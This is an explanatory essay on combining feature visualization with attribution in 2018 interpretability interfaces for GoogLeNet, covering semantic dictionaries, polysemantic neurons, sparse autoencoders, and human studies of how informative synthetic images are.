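# Combining Feature Visualization with Attribution in the Interpretability Interfaces of 2018

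## Image classifiers, activations and the methods available in early 2018

An image classifier is a program that labels what a photograph shows. Since about 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, which compute a label through long chains of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the numbers that control these calculations, called weights, until the network labels most of the example photographs correctly. Nobody writes down the rules the network follows, and people can't work them out just by reading its weights. Interpretability research tries to find out what the network is doing.

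By early 2018, researchers had two well-developed methods for interpreting image classifiers. Feature visualization produces a picture of what some part of a network responds to. Attribution estimates how much each part of the input, or of the network, contributed to an output. On 6 March 2018 the online journal Distill published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, in which Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev argued that the two methods should be used together and built interactive displays that combine them. A reader can point at a dog's ear in a photograph and see which detectors inside the network fired there, what those detectors respond to, and which labels that part of the photograph supported. All the displays use one classifier, GoogLeNet.

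### From a photograph to 1,000 scores

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, which many papers call InceptionV1, in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. They designed it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and it set the record there. Some classes differ only slightly, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. According to *Summit* (2019), which describes a later visualization tool for the same network, GoogLeNet's five best guesses include the correct class 89.5% of the time.

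The input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so 150,528 numbers. The output is one number per class, the class score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. The probability of "Labrador retriever" goes up when the other 999 scores fall, even if its own score stays the same, so the difference between score and probability matters when asking what counted in favour of that class. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the scores for this reason, as does the attribution code in Lucid, the software library that accompanied the 2018 article.

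GoogLeNet has 22 layers of weights between input and output, nearly all of them convolutions. A convolution applies the same small detector, a patch of weights covering perhaps 3 by 3 positions, everywhere in the image, so an edge detector that works in the top left corner also works in the bottom right. Each application gives one number, the activation, which measures how strongly the detector fires at that spot. GoogLeNet replaces any negative result with zero, so activations are never negative.

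After a few ordinary convolutions, GoogLeNet runs detectors of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs. Szegedy and colleagues called this arrangement an Inception module. The network has nine, and interpretability researchers usually treat their outputs as its main layers, named from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the output. Much of the 2018 article deals with the sixth, mixed4d, which has 528 detectors. Of these, 112 take input from a single position in the layer below, 288 from a 3 by 3 patch and 64 from a 5 by 5 patch. The other 64 work on the output of a pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

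### A block of 103,488 numbers

Any layer between the input and the output is a hidden layer, and for each photograph it produces a block of activations. Olah and colleagues picture this block as a cube. Two of its axes give the position in the image, and the third runs through the channels, each of which is one detector applied at every position. A neuron is one channel at one position. In mixed4d the block is 14 positions wide, 14 high and 528 channels deep, which makes 196 positions and 103,488 neurons. (The article's phrase "tens of thousands of neurons" fits the last layers better, such as mixed5b, which has 50,176.) The photograph is 224 pixels wide, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. Each neuron's value depends on a much wider area than that, because every earlier convolution combines information from surrounding positions.

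The block's shape changes with depth, from a 28 by 28 grid with 256 channels in mixed3a to a 7 by 7 grid with 1,024 channels in mixed5b. Deeper layers therefore represent position less precisely but have more detectors for what is in the image.

The block of activations can be cut in three natural ways. Here $a[x, y, c]$ is the activation at column $x$, row $y$ and channel $c$, and a colon in place of an index means all values of that index.

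| Slice | Notation | How many in mixed4d | Numbers in each | What it tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $a[x, y, c]$ | 103,488 | 1 | How strongly one detector fired at one spot |
| Position | $a[x, y, :]$ | 196 | 528 | Everything the layer detected at one spot |
| Channel | $a[:, :, c]$ | 528 | 196 | Where in the image one detector fired |

The 528 numbers at one position are its activation vector. The 196 numbers of one channel form a small map that one can lay over the photograph. A comment in one of the Lucid notebooks labels channel 479 of mixed4d "bird beaks". If the label is right, that channel's map for a photograph of a heron should be high in a few cells around the beak and near zero elsewhere. The activation vector at the beak would contain the value for channel 479 and 527 others, some of them probably large too, since the same cell may contain feathers and an eye.

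Activations are hard to interpret because they come without labels. Pixels and class names have obvious meanings, which is probably why so much of the earlier work concentrated on the network's input and output. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) write, in a blog post also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, that asking which neurons fired in the middle of the network gets you something like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which does not help even an expert.

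### Two methods, each with half of the answer

Feature visualization shows what such a neuron responds to by generating an image that strongly activates it. The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes, the reverse of training. The procedure starts from random noise, runs it through the network, computes how the chosen activation would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) took 2,560 such steps for each image in *Feature Visualization*. Without further constraints, the result is fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. They therefore shifted, rescaled and rotated the image slightly at every step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes. They also took the steps in a transformed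 version of the image that keeps fine detail from dominating. The target can be a neuron, a whole channel (their usual choice) or any mixture of channels. Real photographs that excite the neuron, known as dataset examples, are an alternative, but they show everything that tends to accompany the cause of the activation along with the cause itself.

Attribution begins with a particular photograph and a particular answer. The most intuitive version is to cover part of the photograph and watch whether the answer changes, which Zeiler and Fergus did in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The usual form, the saliency map, comes from Simonyan and colleagues. Suppose the class score were just a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w \cdot I + b$. Then the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but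 close to any one photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A single backward pass through the network computes the gradient of a class score with respect to every colour value in the image. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these gradients, kept the largest of the three at each pixel, and displayed the result as a heatmap.

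The maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to outline objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, with a network trained only on class labels. It failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry a year earlier, which had learned from marked locations. However, the derivative picks out the pixels where the smallest change would move the score most, and these need not be the pixels that produced the score. The 2018 article uses a variant that multiplies the derivative by the activation.

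Feature visualization can show that a channel responds to floppy ears, but the synthetic image is the same whichever photograph the network is given, and it doesn't show whether the channel affected the label. For a photograph of a dog, a saliency map for "Labrador retriever" may highlight the head without showing whether the network was responding there to the ear, the texture of the fur or the collar. A person would want to know both that a floppy-ear detector fired at that spot and how much it raised the Labrador score. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had already conceded in 2017 that feature visualization by itself would never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and the 2018 announcement described the missing part as the connection between the neurons and what the network does in practice.

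### Methods without interfaces, interfaces without methods

Olah and colleagues blamed the gap partly on a division of labour. Machine learning researchers, they wrote, had focused on powerful methods, studied each one in isolation and neglected turning them into something a person could use. Researchers in human-computer interaction had begun to build rich interfaces for neural networks but had "not yet engaged deeply" with those methods. Their main example was the saliency map, which shows one class at a time, offers no way to probe a point that looks interesting, and uses the pixel as its unit. A pixel means little apart from its neighbours, and its value changes with the brightness of the photograph.

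This is a fair description of saliency maps but a bit sweeping for the field as a whole, and the article allows for a few exceptions. It also acknowledges that its approach is closely related to class activation mapping, a family of methods that attributes a class to positions in a hidden layer. Those methods overlay the result on the photograph, so the user never learns what the layer detected at the highlighted spot.

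The idea of combining these methods predated the article. In June 2015, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) described generating a picture of a banana from random noise. It also showed that one network's pictures of dumbbells included a muscular arm, presumably because the training photographs seldom showed dumbbells on their own. The code became DeepDream and started a small art movement. That same year, Mordvintsev built several interface demonstrations that combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction, which compresses many numbers into a few that a display can show. Early in 2017, Olah generalized that work and added attribution, which explains what caused the output. Satyanarayan, a visiting researcher at Google Brain, built most of the final interfaces, and Johnson and Ye contributed others.

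The team released Lucid with the article, along with notebooks that run in a web browser and redraw the article's views for any photograph the user supplies. Outsiders could therefore check the article's findings on photographs that the team had not picked. Drawing a synthetic image of every channel takes a few hours on a graphics processor, so the team also provided ready-made sheets for GoogLeNet. Lucid's maintainers describe it as research code that volunteers look after, and it does not support version 2 of TensorFlow, the framework it is built on.

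Olah and colleagues used GoogLeNet because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not know why. An interface that shows a picture for every neuron will look best on such a network, so success there is weaker evidence that it would work on others. According to Lucid's notebook on semantic dictionaries, networks with more entangled neurons may need different views. Researchers still study GoogLeNet, long after better classifiers replaced it, partly because so much is known about it. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) examines the same group of layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, with a newer technique that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

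### A puppy, a kitten and a question

A photograph of a puppy and a kitten together recurs in the article and in the notebooks. It is a useful test because two of GoogLeNet's classes fit it, "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". One can ask which of the 196 positions and which of the 528 channels in mixed4d favoured the dog and which favoured the cat, and a sensible method should give different answers. If the picture showed only one animal, nearly everything in it would support the same label, and a display that merely highlighted the animal would look correct. *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* (Olah, 2018) used the same pair for a general audience, pointing to floppy ear detectors that respond to the dog. The test is also easy, because the animals sit apart and anybody can guess beforehand that ears and snouts will matter.

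Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative and devoted a section of the article to trust. They proposed a demanding standard, that using an interface should not lead people to wrong conclusions about the model, but the article contains no experiment with users that would test it. Someone who moves the cursor to the puppy's ear, finds a row of floppy-ear pictures and sees that they count towards "Labrador retriever" will very likely feel that the classifier now makes sense. That feeling would be justified if the pictures showed what the neurons actually respond to, the attributions identified what moved the score, and the person could then predict what GoogLeNet would do with a different, more difficult photograph. The person could just as easily feel this way because the display is attractive and matches what people already believe about dogs.

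## Semantic dictionaries

The simplest display in the 2018 article is the semantic dictionary, and most of the other displays build on it. Olah and colleagues make one by pairing every activation in a layer with a synthetic image of the neuron that produced it, then sorting the pairs by the size of the activation. For the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the photograph through GoogLeNet and keep the activations of one layer, say mixed4d.
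2. Pick a position, for instance the one over the puppy's ear, and take its activation vector of 528 numbers.
3. Sort the numbers from largest to smallest.
4. Next to each number, show the synthetic image of its channel and a bar whose height is proportional to the activation.

When the user moves the cursor to another position, the display repeats every step after the first. The photograph determines only which pictures appear and how tall their bars are. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights, so 528 pictures made in advance are enough for all 103,488 neurons. The released version shows the four strongest entries at each position.

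Olah and colleagues thought many of the pictures resembled familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. According to Google's announcement, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a dictionary turns an unhelpful statement about neuron 538 into "the floppy ear detector fired". This description is much easier to understand, but the picture alone doesn't fully support it. A synthetic image shows that something like a floppy ear strongly excites the neuron. Calling the neuron a floppy ear detector also assumes that little else excites it strongly.

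### What a sorted list leaves out

Suppose a layer had only eight channels, with activations of 9, 6, 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 at some position. A list of the top three would account for 20 of the total 30, and the user would never see the five neurons that make up the other third. With 528 channels, the hidden part can be much larger. If the four strongest activations were 9, 6, 5 and 2 and the other 524 averaged 0.1, the hidden activations would add up to about 52, more than twice the 22 shown.

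A small activation can also matter more than a large one, because later layers multiply each activation by a weight. If, in the example with eight channels, each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the score for "Labrador retriever" in the three strong neurons and 1 in the five weak ones, the three listed neurons contribute 2 to the score and the five unlisted ones contribute 10. The dictionary shows which neurons fired most strongly, but finding out how much each one contributed to the score requires attribution.

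The length of the tail depends on the network. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) measured it in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In the first fully connected layer, they needed the 2,782 most variable of the 4,096 neurons to account for 80% of the variance in the activations, but only 42 principal components, which are the mixtures of neurons along which the activations vary most. In most layers, deleting the top components also hurt the network's accuracy more than deleting the top neurons did. AlexNet is a different network from GoogLeNet, and variance across many photographs differs from the share of one activation vector, but four neurons would still be a very incomplete summary of a layer like that.

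### Words, photographs and the other kind of dictionary

Researchers already had an automatic way to attach meanings to neurons, using words. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, assembled photographs with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each channel $k$ they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed and marked the areas of every photograph above that threshold. They then measured how well the marked areas matched the areas that had the label for a concept $c$:

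$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

$M_k(x)$ is the marked area in photograph $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the area labeled with concept $c$, and the sums run over the photographs. The channel counts as a detector for the concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two areas of equal size pass if about 8% of each overlaps the other. If a channel passes for several concepts, it keeps only the one with the highest ratio.

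Labels of this kind have advantages over pictures because researchers can count them, search them and use them to compare networks, as Zhou and colleagues did for several architectures. But a channel scores badly if it responds to something that isn't on the list, even if its meaning would be clear to a person. The list is also coarse. The labelling merges "left front cat leg" into "cat", "leg" and a colour, so no label could identify a channel that responds only to left legs. A picture also leaves room for different readings. People asked to describe the same channels sometimes disagreed with the method, writing "windows" for one where it had found "chequered" and "horizontal lines" for another where it had found "crosswalk".

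Olah and colleagues say that a semantic dictionary could also show dataset examples, at the price of the incidental detail that synthetic images avoid.

In current interpretability research, the word "dictionary" usually refers to something else, a set of directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the standard recipe. A small network turns each activation vector $v$ into a longer list of numbers $\phi(v)$, and then tries to rebuild $v$ from that list:

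$$\phi(v) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\top}(v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{dec}^{\top}\,\phi(v) + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two tables of weights, $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$, and the offset $b$ to make the following quantity small:

$$\|v - \hat{v}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\phi(v)\|_1$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes the total size of the numbers in the list, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Each row of $W_{dec}$ is then a learned direction, a particular mixture of neurons that the autoencoder can switch on separately. Training doesn't explain what these directions mean. A semantic dictionary takes a set of directions as given and explains them.

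For this reason the two kinds of dictionary fit together. Olah and colleagues point out that a semantic dictionary works with any basis of activations. Given directions $d_1, \dots, d_K$, one writes the activation vector at a position as a weighted sum,

$$a[x, y, :] \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k\, d_k$$

sorts the weights $z_k$, and shows next to each a synthetic image made to excite the direction $d_k$. The ordinary version is the special case in which every direction is a single channel and its weight is the activation.

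Single channels were a reasonable place to start. When Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated a layer's axes so that each mixed many channels, the layer could distinguish objects as well as before, but its axes matched far fewer concepts. *Feature Visualization* similarly reports, from inspection, that random directions in GoogLeNet often looked interpretable, but less often than neurons did.

### Why use pictures of neurons at all

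The argument for semantic dictionaries depends on three claims: that a neuron means the same thing from one photograph to the next, that the synthetic image shows that meaning, and that a picture loses less of the meaning than a word would. Olah and colleagues state the first two as assumptions in their section on trust, and argue for the third where they introduce the dictionaries.

A neuron's weights are fixed, so it always computes the same function of the pixels. Its meaning is consistent in a useful sense only if the photographs that strongly activate it share something a person would recognize. The team's evidence for this came from its earlier work on GoogLeNet, which examined photographs that activated each neuron to different degrees and tried to generate dissimilar images that activated the same neuron. The team judged many neurons to be consistent, but it did not count them, and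 it had picked a network whose neurons seemed unusually meaningful.

The pictures in a semantic dictionary were made without a generative model, a second network that would have made them less accurate by pulling them towards realistic photographs. Whatever appears in a picture is therefore there because it made the neuron fire more, which is a good reason to trust it, but the picture can still be badly incomplete. *Feature Visualization* shows this with unit 143 of mixed4a, whose synthetic image has eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. Other images generated for the same neuron included some without eyes and one with upward curves, and the paper concludes that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. The photographs that excited the neuron supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. A semantic dictionary shows one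 picture per neuron, so anyone who saw only this one would probably have thought of a dog's head.

The best evidence for preferring pictures to words is that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to respond to slightly different degrees of droop, lengths and surroundings. The words "floppy ear" don't capture those differences. Olah and colleagues add that some familiar sights have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. They also suggest that a network may learn abstractions so foreign to people that words could not describe them at all. They give no example, and it is hard to see how a person would recognize such an abstraction from a picture either.

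People tend to turn the pictures in a semantic dictionary back into words. The article itself uses "floppy ear" and "dog snout" to explain what a dictionary shows. Two people may interpret the same synthetic image differently without noticing, whereas others can at least see and check a written label. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), who had people study features of six image models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, warn that a person can name a feature confidently but inaccurately. They also note that a person may be able to predict where a feature will fire and still be unable to describe it, which favours pictures.

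### Cats, foxes and cars

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard example in GoogLeNet is unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, fox faces, and car bodies. The 2018 article acknowledges finding many neurons without a clean meaning, including polysemantic ones.

Suppose a user points at a car in a photograph of a street, and unit 55 is at the top of the list. If the unit's only picture shows a cat's face, the user will conclude that the network saw something like a cat there. The display is correct, since cat faces do excite the neuron and it did fire. But the entry shows what excites the neuron most in general, and the user wanted to know what excited it in this photograph.

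When a neuron responds to several kinds of object, the interface can show several pictures for it. The method, from *Feature Visualization*, generates a set of images together and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. For unit 55 it produces cats, foxes and cars. A user with the cursor on a car would see a car among the pictures and pick that one, but this choice relies on the user's own recognition of the car. If the network had mistaken the front of the car for an animal's face, the user would have seen the same pictures and made the same choice, and that is the sort of mistake one would most like an interpretability tool to reveal. Rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, into the pictures.

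The article also replies that people can usefully think of a feature as a detector even if it is imperfect, and that noticing when it misfires can be interesting. This works for the fur neuron, which has a main meaning to which the spoon is an exception. Noticing the spoon helps people understand what the neuron responds to as fur. The reply is much weaker for unit 55, because neither cats nor cars are the exception there.

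Middling activations cause a different problem, which affects clean neurons as well. A synthetic image shows the strongest stimulus the procedure could find, but most activations in a dictionary are far below the neuron's maximum. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that the inputs that excite a neuron weakly are often very different from those that excite it strongly and can't be reliably predicted from them, and it proposes describing a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts instead. Word labels have the same problem. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a channel's activations, which is about one position per photograph in a layer of 196 positions.

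Sorting makes the problem worse, because the released code ranks neurons by raw activation. In the earlier example, the neuron at 9 might often reach 60, in which case 9 is a weak response, while the neuron at 5 might never have gone higher. The list still puts the neuron at 9 first, with a picture of what it responds to at 60. Dividing each activation by the neuron's largest recorded value would be an easy improvement, although rarely active neurons would then crowd the top of the list.

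### Learned directions in place of neurons

The remaining reply was to rotate the dictionary so that its entries are directions that separate the meanings better than neurons do. This was mostly a hope in 2018 but has since become a large research programme.

A toy example shows why a sparse autoencoder could give clearer entries than a dictionary of neurons. In a layer with two channels, A might fire for cats and cars, and B for cats and spoons. Over a cat the activation vector is (6, 6), and a dictionary of neurons shows two ambiguous entries. A dictionary could instead use three directions of length one, where "cat" is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, "car" is $(1,0)$ and "spoon" is $(0,1)$. The vector (6, 6) can then be built from about 8.5 of "cat", or from 6 of "car" and 6 of "spoon". A sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty on the sum of these amounts, which is 8.5 for the cat and 12 for the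 car with the spoon, so training favours the cat and the user sees one clear entry. This answer would be wrong if a car and a spoon really shared that position, so the method depends on such coincidences being rare, as this one is. The hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them in this way is called superposition.

Tests on real classifiers support the idea, though the gains are moderate. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with learned directions (found by matrix factorization) in two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants saw photographs that strongly excited a neuron or a direction and chose which of two new photographs belonged with them. In ResNet50 they were right 85.1% of the time for directions and 76.2% for neurons, and in VGG16 81.5% and 77.1%.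 Guessing would give 50%. The advantage grew in deeper layers. However, the researchers learned each direction from the 300 photographs that most excited one neuron, and they leave open how well directions learned from a whole layer would do.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports a much larger difference for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, in which one neuron fires for both cellphones and rulers. The paper scores each unit by how similar the images that excite it are to one another, and this score agreed with people's judgement in 79% of comparisons. In each layer tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best learned feature scored at least 0.57, even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had neurons. With 64 times as many features as neurons, the best score reached 1.00. These figures compare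 only the best of each kind, and a much larger set will tend to have a higher top score. A feature that fires for a handful of near-identical photographs would also score close to 1 but be of little use.

Unlike a trained model's neurons, learned directions can change when one learns them again. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same sparse autoencoder several times on the same activations of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, changing only the random starting point. When they matched the directions of two runs as closely as possible, the average similarity was around 0.5, where 1 means identical. They took this to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts reappear in a rerun. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in the next. A semantic dictionary built on such an autoencoder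 would show different entries for the same photograph of a rabbit depending on the run. Fel and colleagues largely removed the instability by requiring every direction to be an average of real activation vectors, or close to one.

The directions also vary in clarity from model to model. Colin and colleagues (2026) compared models using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. People asked to point to where a feature would fire scored 86 for an ordinary supervised classifier and 71 for DINOv2. Guessing would score 50. Many of DINOv2's features made little sense to participants. Features that fired in a small area of the image were the easiest to understand.

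Some researchers doubt that neurons need replacing, at least in every case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Neurons also need no separate training and stay the same from one analysis to the next. Whether the result holds for image classifiers is an open question, and the experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16 suggest that learned directions have an advantage there.

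Even a perfectly clean direction needs an illustration or description in the dictionary, and providing one has become harder. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that some features in vision transformers, a newer type of network, are not tied to any one place in the image. The common practice of showing the photographs that most activate a feature can fail for these, because the viewer can't tell which part of each photograph matters. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes giving the network a blank white image, artificially activating one feature, and having an attached language model describe the image. Since the image is empty, whatever the model describes must come from the feature. This provides the causal link that Olah and colleagues wanted from synthetic images, but the dictionary entry is a phrase instead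 of an image.

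## How much the synthetic images tell people about a neuron

A semantic dictionary relies on its images to show what each neuron responds to. When Olah and colleagues published the article in 2018, the main evidence that the images did so was the team's own inspection of GoogLeNet. Researchers in Tübingen later found a way to measure how well such images do this. If a synthetic image conveys what a channel responds to, someone who has studied the image should be able to predict which new photographs will excite the channel, and running the photographs through the network shows whether the prediction was right.

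### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to run such a test on the hidden layers of a convolutional neural network (CNN). They used GoogLeNet and the image-making method from *Feature Visualization*. On each trial, the participant saw reference images for one channel, typically nine that excited it strongly and nine that excited it as little as possible. They also saw two new photographs, one from those that excite the channel most and one from those that excite it least. The participant picked the one they thought excited the channel more, rated their confidence, and then learned whether they were right. The reference images were either synthetic images or photographs, and in one condition there were none.

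Without reference images, people were close to the 50% that guessing would give. With them, the share of correct answers depended on the kind of image and on how many people saw:

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
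| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Synthetic images help people predict what a channel will do, but photographs help more. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, people also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were more often certain of their correct answers.

The bottom row of the table is the closest to a semantic dictionary, which shows one picture per neuron and no picture of what fails to activate it. With a single synthetic image, people scored only 14 points above chance, even though the choices in the task were unusually clear-cut.

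Borowski and colleagues found little support for the common suspicion that the pictures in publications are a flattering selection. They compared channels that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as interpretable, plus a few they chose themselves, with channels picked at random. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant for either kind of reference image. With only ten participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but probably not a large one. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't.

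Participants disagreed about whether the synthetic images made sense. Their average rating was neutral, and a few found them exhausting to interpret. Channels with clear object parts or shapes were easy to interpret, while those with very varied reference images were hard. The researchers say they were often surprised that people had found the right answer, and could not explain how people had done it.

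One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage, since the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people want to understand how networks behave on real photographs, and that supporters of synthetic images say it is a strength that these images need not look realistic. This is a good answer if the aim is prediction, but a weaker one if the aim is to know which part of the photograph matters, because a person can match one photograph of a spaniel to another without knowing whether the channel responds to the ears, the fur or the lawn.

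Another weakness of the task is that people seem able to answer some questions by elimination. In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the task, for two other networks, and replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the exact middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the channel. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the convolutional network ResNet50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, apparently by using the weakly exciting images to rule out one of the answers. If the weak images all show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably wrong. Three of Borowski's participants had also said that the weak images mattered to their decisions. Some of the 82% and the 92% may therefore reflect elimination rather than an understanding of the channel. The single-image scores don't have this problem, since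 participants in that condition saw no weak images.

### Covering part of a photograph

The argument for synthetic images was that they isolate the cause of an activation, not that they make it easier to match photographs. Photographs also show whatever tends to accompany the cause. Dog eyes, for instance, nearly always appear with dog faces, so a set of photographs may not reveal which of the two a channel responds to. The 2018 article adopts this earlier argument.

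Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, turned the argument into a prediction. Someone who knows what causes an activation should know what will happen when that cause disappears. If a channel responds to eyes, covering the eyes should lower its activation a lot, and covering the nose should not. The researchers prepared each trial as follows:

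1. Take a photograph that strongly excites the channel.
2. Slide a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels across it and record the activation at every position.
3. Make one copy with the square where the activation falls most, and another with the square where it falls least.
4. Show both copies next to nine reference images and ask which copy excites the channel more.

They tested 18 channels from nine layers of GoogLeNet and recruited 323 people online, with 50 in each of five conditions. Participants saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot, or no reference images. Two of the researchers also did the whole task to estimate the best a person could do.

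People scored 60% without reference images and between 66% and 68% with any of the four kinds. The improvement from having references was statistically significant, but the differences among the four kinds were not. The two researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. If synthetic images isolate causes and photographs do not, people who saw synthetic images should have done better than those who saw photographs, but they did not do significantly better.

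People could reach 60% without reference images because some rules of thumb work without any knowledge of the channel. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the area with less contrast. Reference images therefore added only a few points to what people could score with common sense alone.

The experiment was also limited because the two squares sat at the best and worst positions in the photograph, so many trials probably came down to covering the animal or covering the background. Someone who wrongly believed that the channel responds to whole faces would still get such a trial right, which leaves little chance for the supposed advantage of synthetic images to appear. A square of fixed size also can't separate an eye from the face around it very well. Scores rose when the two copies of the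 photograph differed more in activation, and they varied a lot between channels. People did well on one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black, scored close to chance on most, and did clearly worse than chance on one.

The experiment doesn't show that the synthetic images misrepresent the channels, because the images may contain the right information in a form that people cannot use. Participants who saw only synthetic images agreed with one another less than those who saw photographs, which fits this explanation. For an interface, it hardly matters which is true, because the images are there for people to read.

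### Whether the network treats the images like photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested, without human participants, whether GoogLeNet processes synthetic images the way it processes photographs. They used the units of the last layer because each corresponds to one class, so it is clear what it should respond to. A good synthetic image for the "tabby cat" unit should contain cat features such as paws and whiskers, and should therefore activate roughly the same units on its way through the network as photographs of tabby cats do.

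To measure this, they compared the activations that two images produce in a layer, using a rank correlation $\rho$. It is 1 when both images put the layer's units in the same order of activation and about 0 when the two orders have nothing to do with each other. Two photographs of the same class set the upper end of the scale, and two photographs of different classes set the lower end:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic, same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}$$

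A score of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of different classes, such as a pizza and a cat, resemble one another.

The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose only in the last third. The network classifies a synthetic cat as a cat, but in most layers the image excites units that real cats don't particularly excite. A mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because *Feature Visualization* had described those layers as responding to parts of objects.

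Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is good for class units, but it applies less directly to the channels in a semantic dictionary. A dictionary for mixed4d uses images optimized for hidden channels, which have fewer layers between them and the pixels. Geirhos and colleagues chose the last layer because hidden channels have no agreed class of photographs to compare with. One could still repeat the comparison with a channel's dataset examples in place of a class, which would test the dictionaries much more directly.

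### What a maximum leaves open

Even a synthetic image that showed a channel's strongest possible stimulus would leave most of the channel's behaviour undetermined. Suppose two channels both reach their maximum of 60 on the same picture of a floppy ear and both give 0 on a blank image. On a photograph of a spaniel, the first channel gives 40, but the second gives only 5 because it also needs a saturated background, which the optimized picture has and the photograph lacks. The two channels would have identical entries in a semantic dictionary.

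Geirhos and colleagues made this precise. Let $f(x)$ be the activation for image $x$, with smallest value $f_{\min}$ and largest value $f_{\max}$. Somebody who knows only these two values can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range:

$$\left| f(x) - \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2} \right| \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

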